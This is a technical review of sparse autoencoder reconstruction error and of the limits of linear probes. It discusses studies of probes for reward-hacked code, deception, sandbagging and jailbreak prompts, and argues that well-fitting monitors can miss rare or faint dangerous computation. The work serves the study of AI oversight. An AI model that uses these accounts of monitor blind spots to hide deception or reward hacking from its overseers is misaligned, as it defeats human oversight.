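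In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and Stolfo (2025) studied dense SAE directions, meaning those that are active very often. Many formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which lets an SAE represent positive and negative values of one quantity. The researchers removed the subspace spanned by the dense directions from the activations and trained new SAEs on what remained. Few new dense directions appeared, which suggests that dense structure comes from the activations rather than from SAE training. Some of the original directions tracked position or part of speech, and others affected the certainty or first letter of the model's output.

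These are dense directions that SAEs did learn, so the study doesn't measure how much dense structure remains in the error. The breakdown above allows a rough estimate. About 3% of the activation's variance would remain as linear error even with an infinitely large dictionary, so this error can't consist of features that a larger dictionary would learn. Engels and colleagues attribute it to the dense component and suggest adding an always-active channel to SAEs. Shi and colleagues point out that the estimate would be too high if part of the SAE's introduced error is also linearly predictable.

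### Curves cut into pieces

A curved representation can also be costly to reconstruct. Consider points on a circle of radius 1 and an SAE that may use only one direction at a time, with N directions spaced evenly around the circle. The best reconstruction of a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction misses it by sin φ. The angle is at most π/N, so the average squared error is approximately

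π² / (3N²).

With seven directions, the FVU is about 6%. With ten times as many, it is about a hundred times smaller, so curvature doesn't put a lower limit on it in this case. If the SAE could use two directions at a time, four would be enough to reconstruct the circle exactly.

Adding directions to the dictionary helps much less when the surface has more dimensions. Covering an m-dimensional sphere with patches of width s takes about s^(−m) patches, so with N directions the squared error falls only as N^(−2/m). When m is 20, a tenfold larger dictionary reduces the error by about a fifth. A decline this slow could easily look like a floor over the range of sizes researchers can train.

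Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for such an effect in 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer they estimated the intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways in which activations vary locally) and how far nearby activations depart from a flat plane. These and related measures predicted how quickly the error fell as dictionary size grew, even in layers left out of the fit. A layer's depth alone didn't predict this reliably. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, and found that a higher intrinsic dimension slowed the fall in error, while stronger curvature left more error at the largest dictionary size.

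The evidence that curvature causes a floor in real models is weaker. Only two dictionary sizes are available at every layer of each model, and two points aren't enough to distinguish a floor from a slow decline. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor only at the few layers with three or more sizes, where the estimates followed the predicted order.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examines how SAEs of five designs, trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, represent the curves formed by concepts such as temperature, colour and years. For each concept, the researchers selected SAE directions one at a time to explain as much of the curve as possible. The explained variance kept rising long after they had selected enough directions to span the space that the curve occupies. Most of the SAEs represented years with some directions that became active every ten years, matching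 the last digit, and others that depended on the decade.

These SAEs represent curves in many overlapping pieces, which makes individual directions hard to interpret. This doesn't necessarily make the reconstruction worse, and the study doesn't measure how much of the SAE error comes from curves.

### Failures of the SAE itself

An SAE can leave a large error even when the data contain no dense or curved structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The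 fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The test is hard, because 20 active features are a lot for 100 dimensions. But it shows that an FVU of 29%, close to what SAEs leave unexplained in real models, can arise when every feature is sparse and linear. The gradient-pursuit experiment doesn't rule out this explanation for real models, since it improved only the encoder. If the dictionary is wrong, a better search through it may not help much.

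Korznikov and colleagues then tested how much SAEs gain from learning their directions. In one baseline they fixed the directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The table shows results for JumpReLU SAEs with 160 active directions at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

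| SAE | Variance explained | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 15% |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 79% | 21% |
| Encoder fixed at random | 60% | 40% |
| Directions fixed at random | 58% | 42% |

The baseline whose directions stayed near their starting points also almost matched the trained SAE on other common tests, including how well a language model could describe its directions. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They stress that they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs in general.

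Learned directions clearly help an SAE reconstruct activations, even if they aren't the network's own features. Fixing the directions completely nearly tripled the unexplained variance. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of each direction's squared length free for training to change, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions, so directions held to that limit are only partly random.

A low FVU also doesn't mean that an SAE has captured what a network learned in training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs for untrained language models often reconstruct activations about as well as SAEs for trained ones. Part of the variance that an SAE explains may therefore come from the input text and the network's architecture.

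Another check is whether SAEs with different random starting points learn the same dictionary. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tests this on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different runs were no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 2.4 times the random level. In Pythia-410M, it eventually exceeded four times the random level. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same problem when compute is limited. If researchers stop training as soon as the error levels off, part of what they study may be specific to one unfinished dictionary.

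Newer SAE designs have not made the error much smaller. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that four recent designs trained on Llama-3.1-8B (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) left 11% to 16% of the variance unexplained. Doubling the dictionary size changed this by little more than one percentage point in either direction. Allowing more active directions usually reduced the error more. All the SAEs had the same amount of training data, so the larger ones may have needed more.

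Cross-layer transcoders replace the computation of the feed-forward blocks, using directions that can contribute to several later layers. Shi and colleagues report that with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million directions in an 18-layer model, 61% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, followed paths that avoided the unexplained error. The figure was 37% for separate transcoders at each layer with the same total size. These percentages measure influence on the output, not variance, so the remaining 39% isn't comparable with an FVU.

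### Whether SAE errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee called SAE errors "pathological" because replacing activations with SAE reconstructions damaged a model's predictions more than moving the activations the same distance in random directions. According to Zaher and colleagues, the increase in loss can be several times larger, depending on the layer.

Two follow-up studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, instead compared SAE errors with shifts in activations along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. According to Engels and colleagues, SAE errors did no extra harm in this comparison.

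The replies are convincing on the narrow question of whether the errors are abnormal. A random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions points mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and later layers may barely respond to a change along it. The difference between two real activations lies along directions in which activations do vary, as do the features that an SAE omits. SAE errors therefore do more damage than noise, but no more than changes of the same size that resemble real differences between activations. We would expect this if the errors contain real features.

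The total damage can still be large. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million directions. The model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

SAE training rewards reconstructing any high-variance direction, whether or not the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE used 593 of its directions for it, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

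## When the signal of interest lies in the reconstruction error

Researchers who have a linear probe for a property, such as harmful intent, can use it to test directly whether an SAE's error contains that property, which the error's total size doesn't show. This works because the probe's output is exactly the sum of a part from the SAE's reconstruction and a part from its error.

### Splitting a probe's output

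Let e again stand for the SAE error. For a probe with weights w and intercept c,

w·x + c = w·SAE(x) + w·e + c.

The reconstruction is a constant vector b plus a sum of dictionary directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ, so the split can go further:

w·x + c = (c + w·b) + Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e.

Each SAE feature contributes its strength times its overlap with the probe's direction, and the last term is the contribution of everything the SAE missed.

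To express the parts as shares, it is safest to compare the averages of the two classes, since the constants then cancel. If Δ stands for the difference between the class averages,

w·Δx = w·ΔSAE(x) + w·Δe.

Dividing by the left side gives two shares that add up to 1. One share can be negative if the two parts push the probe in opposite directions.

The shares can differ greatly from the SAE's overall FVU. In the three-coordinate example, the SAE error was (0, 3z² − 1, 0), which accounted for 37.5% of the variance. This error contributes none of the output of a probe for z and all of the output of a probe for z².

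Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case in the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component. A few extremely large values put nearly all the variance along that component, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. A probe that reads from the other directions could lose much of its signal in the reconstruction, even though the overall variance explained is high.

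Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error and sparsity can also preserve different properties. Deshpande (2026) proved this with a two-dimensional example in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, then trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra penalty for changing the predictions of linear probes. The penalty reduced the average change in predictions by about 11% with almost no effect on reconstruction error, but the ordinary SAEs still preserved some targets better.

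The share of the class difference that the reconstruction keeps doesn't determine how well a probe works on the reconstruction. Take the earlier activation (y + n, n), with y equal to +1 or −1, and suppose that an SAE drops the second coordinate. The reconstruction, (y + n, 0), keeps the whole class difference, but a probe can no longer subtract the noise n, so the R² of the best linear probe falls from 1 to 0.5. An SAE that shrank every activation to a quarter of its length would keep only 25% of the class difference, yet a new probe could read the property perfectly. Researchers therefore need to apply the original probe to both the reconstruction and the error, and also fit new probes to each.

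### Code written to pass the visible tests

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) applied the split to a published probe for layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. The examples were solutions to programming problems, some correct and others hard-coded to return the outputs needed to pass the visible tests. Such hard-coding is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task.

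The probe's margin, w·x, was 3.84. The SAE's reconstruction contributed 1.00 of this and the error 2.84, or 26% and 74%.

The researchers also trained a sparse mask, which gives each SAE feature a weight between 0 and 1, to reproduce the probe's output with few features. Deleting the mask's top 50 features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the raw activation. With larger masks, the share flipped on the raw activation never exceeded 4.5%. This small effect is unsurprising given the split, since deleting the entire reconstruction would remove only 1.00 from a typical margin of 3.84 and leave its sign unchanged.

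Without the split, a researcher who worked only with the reconstruction could have concluded that these 50 features explain a good part of the probe's decisions. Tiwari and colleagues treat the case as a warning to check, before interpreting the SAE's features, that it preserves the probe's signal.

The experiment measured changes in the probe's predictions, so it doesn't show whether Qwen itself uses the 74% when it writes code. The paper also doesn't report fitting a new probe to the reconstruction, and such a probe might have recovered more than the original did.

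### Features that the probe reads and the model uses

The main experiments in the same study concern truth and do measure the model's behaviour. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". A truth probe at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways. One ranking used the overlap |w·dᵢ| between a feature and the probe's direction. The other used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

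They then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features deleted | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a sparse mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Deleting features high in both rankings changed twice as many answers as deleting those most aligned with the probe, although it moved the probe's output much less. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, where deleting features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers and deleting an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 8.5%.

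The sparse mask's result limits what we can conclude from the study's title. The mask was fitted only to the probe's output, yet its features affected the answers more than any other features tested. Their effect was almost as large as that of deleting the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1% of answers. The formula for the split suggests why ranking by alignment did worse. A feature contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ), but ranking by |w·dᵢ| ignores the strength fᵢ, so a well-aligned feature that is rarely active can rank near the top. Tiwari and colleagues therefore blame the ranking by alignment, not the use of probes to find causal features.

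The flips also didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", 4 changed from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

For this probe, the researchers checked that reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations. This measures similarity across the whole activation, and the coding example shows why the probe's margin must be checked separately.

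### Harmful intent in new kinds of prompt

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study that fitted new probes to SAE reconstructions. They wanted to know whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

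The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests had jailbreaks added, and some had added instructions that made them innocuous, such as to count the words in the text. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocuous instructions that the probes had not seen in training.

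Linear probes on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Probes on the reconstructions did worse, by the amounts shown in the table.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on test data | Loss out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

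If these losses are in AUROC, as in the rest of the study, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.95 out of distribution. It would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% or less for the raw probe. The reconstructions kept enough information to separate the familiar prompts almost perfectly, so a researcher who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

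Smith and colleagues also tried sparse probes, which use only a few SAE features. The best single feature couldn't fit the training data, and probes with about 20 features fit it but transferred less well than ordinary linear probes. The team had expected sparse probes to transfer better, because they would have fewer chances to pick up incidental patterns.

They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or left some out, or that its features may represent incidental patterns as readily as the real signal. The first explanation could account for the failure of sparse probes but not for the loss in the table, because a probe on the full reconstruction can use every feature at once.

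The study and negative results from other groups led the team to give less priority to fundamental research on SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring models and data. During the study, they had noticed from an SAE feature for question marks that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they corrected the data before comparing the probes.

### Replies to the DeepMind results

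Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in an exchange on X, which he copied into the comments, that even an SAE that decomposed activations perfectly might not produce sparse probes that transfer better than ordinary probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. He thought a fairer test would have a person choose which features a classifier may use, based on what the features mean.

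Neel Nanda, one of the study's authors, replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes work and SAEs don't. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but thought the size of the gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He also stressed that many other results had contributed to his change of mind. Tom McGrath defended unsupervised methods as the only way to learn something new about a model.

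Marks's argument is convincing for sparse probes, but it doesn't explain why probes score lower on full reconstructions. If the reconstruction were missing nothing, it would equal the activation, and probes trained on either would score the same.

Another commenter objected that the experiment starts from a human definition of harm. The model might have a slightly different concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", and an SAE that found it would score worse on the benchmark while describing the model better. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. The objection is a good reason not to treat the loss as evidence about what determines the model's behaviour. But the raw probe works on new datasets, which shows that the activation also contains something close to the human definition, and the SAE loses part of it.

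Results on transfer differ between tasks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested whether SAE features for Gemma 2 can identify answerable questions. Probes on raw activations did better than the features within each domain, and the features transferred inconsistently to other domains.

### Traces of fine-tuning data

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) searched the reconstruction error for evidence that a particular document had been used to fine-tune a model. This task, called membership inference, matters for privacy because it can reveal whose data a developer used.

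The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its error, then trained a detector on each. In controlled experiments with Pythia models, replacing activations with their reconstructions weakened detection, and detectors trained on the error recovered much of the loss. Detectors trained on the error outperformed those trained on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. Controls for norm, length and vocabulary didn't explain the pattern, nor did a control with shuffled labels.

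A detector's success on the error doesn't by itself show that the SAE lost anything. An SAE that only shrank its input would leave all the information in both the error and the reconstruction, so the reconstruction has to be tested too. Here detection was also worse on the reconstruction, so the SAEs had lost some of the evidence or made it harder to read.

Methods that remove private information by editing SAE features normally leave the reconstruction error in place, so someone with access to the activations might still detect which documents the developer used.

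### Why an SAE might lose the signal

One possible reason is that the SAE's training data differed from the data under study. According to *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), the SAEs for Qwen3-8B were trained on the base model's activations on pretraining data. Tiwari and colleagues applied one to the chat model, on examples of cheating code. SAEs often transfer fairly well from a base model to its chat version, but the examples may also have been unlike most of the SAE's training data.

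*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* reports a similar failure. SAEs trained on web text could not reconstruct a small Qwen chat model's refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and the proposed solution was to train an SAE on chat data. In the DeepMind study, fine-tuning on chat data closed about half the gap for sparse probes, but reduced the out-of-distribution loss by only about a fifth for probes on the full reconstruction. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference to the sparse probes. Training the SAE on the wrong data therefore explains some of the loss, but probably not most of it.

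A dictionary can also be too small to include a rare concept. If a feature is active on a fraction p of tokens with strength s, and is roughly perpendicular to the others, learning it reduces the average squared error by about ps². A feature active on one token in 100,000 has to be 100 times as strong as one active on one token in 10 to reduce the error equally. Cheating on tests and traces of single documents are likely to be rare in an SAE's training data. The results of O'Neill and colleagues with medical SAEs fit this explanation.

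Anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, and SAE reconstructions lose some of the signal that identifies them. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) tested PatchCore, a system that detects defects in images, on 40 categories. PatchCore's AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.837 when it received SAE reconstructions without the reconstruction error.

The remaining possibility is that the probe relies on a confound, such as a formatting difference between the two classes, and the SAE correctly omits it. This is a serious concern for the coding probe. The main text of *Decodability is Not Causality* describes it as trained on correct and hard-wired code, while the appendix describes a published "diverse deception" probe that the researchers applied to code. If the appendix is accurate, much of the margin could come from properties of the probe's original training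 data that have little to do with cheating on tests.

The DeepMind results count against this explanation for harmful intent. If the SAE had removed mainly confounds, probes on its reconstructions should have transferred better than probes on raw activations, but they transferred worse. SAEs also have no built-in tendency to drop confounds, as the question-mark feature shows.

Researchers can test these explanations by repeating the split with other SAEs and other data. If a larger or better-matched SAE moves the margin into the reconstruction, the first SAE was inadequate. If the probe stops working when formatting and length are matched between the classes, it relied on a confound. To learn whether the model uses the part of the signal in the error, researchers would have to edit that part and observe the model's behaviour, then refit the probe to check that the edit removed the information.

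### Error size as a warning

An SAE's error can be useful even if nobody knows what it contains, because a large error on one input warns that the SAE may be unreliable there. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, use this to decide when to steer an image model. They calculate the FVU separately for each input,

FVU(x) = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² / ‖x − μ‖²,

where μ is the average activation. A value above 1 means the SAE reconstructs the input worse than the average activation would.

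Their method amplifies all the SAE features active on an image before CLIP classifies it. The steered activation, before rescaling to its original length, is

x + α(SAE(x) − b) = x + α(x − b) − αe,

where α sets the strength and b is close to μ. The middle term exaggerates whatever distinguishes the image from the average. The last term is an unwanted contribution from the SAE error, and its length relative to the middle term is about √FVU.

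The researchers trained one SAE on three image collections and found the expected pattern. Steering raised accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-100, where the FVU was about 0.21, and by 3.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, where it was 0.44. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the FVU was 1.93 and accuracy fell by 3.0 points. CUB-200 was part of the SAE's training data, so a high FVU doesn't necessarily mean the inputs are unlike the training data. It contributed far fewer images than the other two collections, and the SAE may have learned few dictionary features for birds.

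The FVU gate turns off steering for any image whose FVU exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires no labels. In the table, it is the 99th percentile of FVU on training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

| Images | Accuracy without steering | Steering every image | Steering with the gate | Share of images steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
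| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 24% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |

The gate prevented the large losses on birds, aircraft and scenes, mostly by switching steering off. It also removed most of the gain on Caltech101. On the satellite images, a stricter threshold reduced the share of images steered to 54% but lowered accuracy to 30.4%, which is worse than steering all of them. A low FVU therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will help.

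The figures for Tiny-ImageNet are inconsistent. The loosest gate left 0.66% of the images unsteered, which could change accuracy by at most 0.66 points. But Chatzoudis and colleagues report 58.6% accuracy with this gate and 59.7% without one, a difference of 1.1 points. The two results probably come from different settings.

For language models, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the error with a measure of how surprising the active features are. With fᵢ for a feature's strength and pᵢ for how often it is active in the SAE's training data, their energy score is

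‖x − SAE(x)‖² / s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ),

where s is the median squared error in training. The second term matters because an SAE can sometimes reconstruct a strange input fairly well by activating many rare features. In a small model trained on stories without typing errors, putting an error in every word increased the number of active features by nearly 30%. The researchers also report that successful jailbreaks stand out as unusual inputs in Llama 3.1 8B.

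Both warnings depend on the total error, so they can miss a small error that lies along a probe's direction. Leaving out the error can change the probe's output by as much as ‖w‖‖e‖. If the error is 10% as long as the activation's distance from the average, its FVU is only 0.01, yet it could contain the entire difference between two classes whose averages are 5% of that distance apart. A check for a particular probe should therefore use w·e, which takes one extra multiplication per coordinate once the SAE has run.

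## The argument that a well-fitting probe can miss dangerous computation

A small SAE error can contain the whole difference between two classes. By the same reasoning, the part of an activation that a probe ignores could contain a computation that matters for safety. The argument has four premises:

1. A probe's fit covers one chosen target on one dataset.
2. The share of an activation's variance that a description explains does not measure how much of the network's behaviour it explains.
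3. Whatever the description leaves out contains structure as well as noise.
4. A dangerous computation could be rare, low in variance or missing from the researchers' labels.

Therefore, a high fit does not show that a network contains no dangerous computation.

The first premise is almost enough to establish the conclusion. A probe for latitude could have an R² of 1 in a network that also computes plans for sabotage, because the fit does not involve sabotage. The other premises are needed to answer the objection that almost nothing is left over, for instance because reverse R² is also high.

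It is easy to slide from this conclusion to a stronger claim, that the leftover probably does contain something dangerous. Bayes' rule keeps the two apart:

odds of danger after seeing the fit = odds before × P(high fit | danger) / P(high fit | no danger).

A latitude probe should fit about equally well whether or not the network is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a good fit barely changes the odds of danger. The stronger claim needs other evidence, such as the model's behavior. The ratio can be far from 1 if the probe targets the danger itself, as a deception probe does, so deception probes are the most important test of the argument.

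### Premise 1: one target and one dataset

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares five kinds of deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes' directions were computed by difference of means or logistic regression, and the probes differed in how they combined the tokens of a response. In each pair of training examples, the model began to state the same true fact, under instructions to be honest in one and deceptive in the other. On held-out facts, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000, and the worst had 0.948.

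Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes on two new datasets. In the first, with 54 examples, the honest and deceptive answers were again identical, and only the background information made one of them a lie. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In the second, with 742 examples, the model played a character with a reason to lie, and the answers themselves differed. The best probe scored 0.706. An earlier study had reached 0.964 on this dataset with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so Bajwa and Poesio suspect that model size explains the drop. The near-perfect scores on familiar data did not indicate that the drop would occur.

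When a probe fails to transfer, the activations may still contain the information it missed. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes for the same model on the role-playing data. These probes scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). New probes trained on each of these datasets, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, scored about 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87. The original probes fit their own data but missed deception that other directions in the same space could detect.

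Yoo and Skapars also searched for small sets of components on which a probe trained on role-playing would transfer. On the two harder datasets, an average of 14 or 15 components was enough to come close to the new probes, while the same number of highest-variance components did much worse. Because the search used labels from the new datasets, it shows that a transferable probe exists but doesn't show that a researcher could find it without those labels.

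*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes also perform poorly when the setting changes to long texts or multi-turn conversations.

A probe can have a high AUROC on realistic data and still miss many deceptive records. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification on records of Gemini models working as agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the deceptive records, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. At the 2% rate, 64% of harmless 50-turn sessions would set off at least one false alarm if false alarms were independent. The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's records, so the probe could detect only what was evident from the record.

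### Premise 2: variance and function

An activation with two coordinates shows how far variance and function can come apart. The first coordinate, u, has a standard deviation of 10 and no effect on the output. The second, v, is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, and the network takes some action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−100v)).

This is 0.99995 when v is 0.1 and 0.00005 when v is −0.1, so v decides the action almost completely.

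One description of the activation reproduces u exactly and replaces v with its average, zero. It leaves only 0.01% of the variance unexplained, but it puts the probability of the action at one half for every input. A second description reproduces v exactly but typically gets u wrong by 1. It leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, a hundred times as much, but predicts the action perfectly.

The example depends on the large weight of 100 on v. Weight decay discourages such weights, but it doesn't make variance a reliable guide to a property's importance. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, an easy property took up far more of a layer's variance than an equally necessary hard one, and this imbalance generally persisted with weight decay and other kinds of regularisation. They report similar imbalances in transformers and convolutional networks.

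They also point out that an intervention may not reveal a neglected signal. Researchers usually use methods such as regression or PCA to choose what to edit, and these methods favour high-variance signals. A strong edit to one signal can then overwhelm another's contribution, making the first look like the only cause.

A more recent study asked whether SAEs with better reconstructions also give better predictions of behaviour. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active SAE features for a prompt, removed different subsets of them and measured the effect on the model's output. They then tried to predict each subset's effect by adding up the effects of single features. Their measure of failure is

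SAR₁ = (variance in behaviour that the best sum leaves unexplained) / (total variance in behaviour across subsets).

The table gives the rank correlations of each prompt's SAR₁ and FVU with two practical errors, across six SAEs at one location in Gemma-3 1B. The sign error is the share of subsets for which the sum predicts a change in the wrong direction. Selection regret is how far the subset that the sum ranks highest falls short of the best one.

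| Task | FVU and sign error | FVU and selection regret | SAR₁ and sign error | SAR₁ and selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Subject–verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Finding the indirect object | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Reconstruction quality was therefore almost useless for judging whether the effects of single features would predict their joint effects. This supports the second premise less directly than it may seem, because Ma and colleagues kept the SAE error in place in every test and never measured the effect of removing it. Their results concern interactions among the features the SAE found. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that something small and neglected can be essential.

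The interactions were also modest in ordinary use. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the sums ranked subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. Predictions were much worse when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding combinations of 16 published feature directions. The correlation was 0.59 for the sums alone and 0.78 when the predictions included interactions between pairs.

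### Premise 3: structure that the network may not use

Unexplained residuals in real networks contain structure, including circles, clusters, further copies of a target and, in one case, 74% of a coding probe's signal. Critics of activation-based methods distinguish features of the activations, which help describe the pattern that activations form, from features of the model, which its later computations use. Their objection is good because a method that looks only at one layer's activations can't tell the two apart.

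A linear probe can fit perfectly and still miss the quantity that determines a network's output. A small example is a network that computes the absolute value of a number x. It has two hidden units, max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), and its output is their sum. The difference between the units is x itself, so a linear probe for x has an R² of 1, although the sign of x never affects the output. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the unused difference accounts for 80% of the hidden layer's variance and the sum for 20%, so PCA would rank the difference first.

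Activations also contain patterns from the data. If a network's two inputs always lie on a complicated curve, that curve will appear in the activations even if the network processes the inputs separately. Real data contain far more patterns than a finite network can learn to use.

A method can also find the right information but divide it into different features from those the model uses. Suppose later layers use colour and shape separately, and the inputs are red or blue squares and circles. An SAE with four directions can represent each input with one active direction if it learns "red square", "red circle" and so on, whereas separate directions for colour and shape would require two active directions per input. Training for sparsity therefore favours the combinations.

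Defenders of SAEs answer that the combinations still show that the model represents red, and that researchers can measure how each combination affects later layers. The critics reply that this concedes their point, since the measurement uses information from outside the layer. They recommend using the weights, or several layers at once, to find features in the first place. Which units the model uses may not matter for a monitor, but it does matter for explaining how the model works.

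The objection weakens the argument about dangerous computation as well as the methods it was aimed at. If structure is often unused, finding structure in a residual is poor evidence of a further computation. Lampinen and colleagues note that in the network with an easy and a hard property, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to the output. Premise 3 is true, but the argument needs the narrower premise that some of the structure in the residual affects behaviour. The hard property is an example of such structure, and so are the parts of SAE errors that change a language model's predictions.

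### Premise 4: rare, faint or unlabelled

Suppose a trigger occurs in one input in a million and shifts the activation by 10 units, as much as u typically varies in the earlier example. This shift adds about 0.0001 to the variance, a millionth of what u contributes. A random test set of 10,000 inputs has a 99% chance of not containing the trigger. If researchers see no dangerous event in n random inputs, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. With 10,000 inputs, the rate could still be as high as about 300 per million.

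A probe could also miss a computation because no direction represents it. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network computes entirely with directions, each of which stands for one understandable concept. If that were true, researchers could in principle list every direction and check the list for dangerous ones. Critics answer that a direction that is active for Arabic text doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic. They argue that explanations by concepts must eventually end in computation that is not itself the reading of a concept. A chess program, for example, may prefer one move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, without any internal variable that stands for the reason.

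Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply this to deception. A chess program can regularly play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another, without having a feature for them. Each one comes out of the search. If lies arose in a similar way, they might have no common internal cause, and there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on some lies to detect others. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, so it is a possibility rather than evidence that deception works this way.

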